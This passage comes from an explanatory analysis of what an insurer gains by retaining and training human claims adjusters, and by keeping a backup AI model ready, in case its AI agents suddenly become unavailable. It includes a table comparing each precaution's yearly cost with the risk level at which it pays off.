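If the extra staff are out of practice, the insurer must be twice as likely to need them before keeping them is worth the money. They get up to speed no faster than new employees, so keeping them only saves the insurer from having to recruit.

Eight experienced adjusters could teach only 16 of the 32 newcomers at first, so the other 16 would have to wait six months. A team with 16 experienced adjusters would need only 24 newcomers and could teach them all at once. The experienced adjusters are then worth more as teachers than for the claims they settle themselves.

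If the yearly chance of a sudden stop were above 18%, its expected cost would exceed the saving of 1.96 million dollars, and the insurer would do better to keep its original 40 adjusters. In the first row of the table, keeping sixteen adjusters instead of eight is worth the expense only if the chance is above 24%. So the best choice is eight adjusters at low risk and all 40, with no work handed over, at high risk. Sixteen become the best choice if teaching is limited and the risk is between about 9% and 16%.

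Real interruptions would also differ from this one because retained adjusters would settle the most urgent claims first, such as those from families who have lost their homes, and leave claims for scratched cars until later. The first eight adjusters would therefore prevent more harm than the next eight.

### Comparing the precautions

The same assumptions give rough costs for two of the cheaper precautions. Suppose keeping a second model ready adds 20% to the agents' bill, or 120,000 dollars a year, and lets the insurer switch in two weeks. Suppose also that the eight retained adjusters spend one day a week settling claims without the agents. Their time would cost up to 128,000 dollars a year, though some of that work is useful.

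| Precaution | Cost per year | Saving in a sudden stop | Yearly chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model, ready in two weeks | $0.12 million | About $10 million, if the supplier fails | 1% |
| Practice for the eight retained adjusters | Up to $0.13 million | $1.2 million | 11% |
| Eight more retained adjusters | $0.64 million | $2.7 million | 24% |

A second model is by far the best value, and it covers the most likely event, the loss of a supplier. The other two precautions are for the rarer case where the insurer can't use any model. Practice may still be worth paying for, because it also helps adjusters notice the agents' mistakes and teach beginners during a planned return.

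These results depend heavily on the cost of a complete stop, which would be far higher for a hospital than for an insurer that pays for spoiled food. An organisation could replace several of the other guesses with measurements by switching its agents off for one type of work for a week and recording how many cases its staff could settle, how many they got wrong and which instructions were missing. The agents could then clear the backlog.
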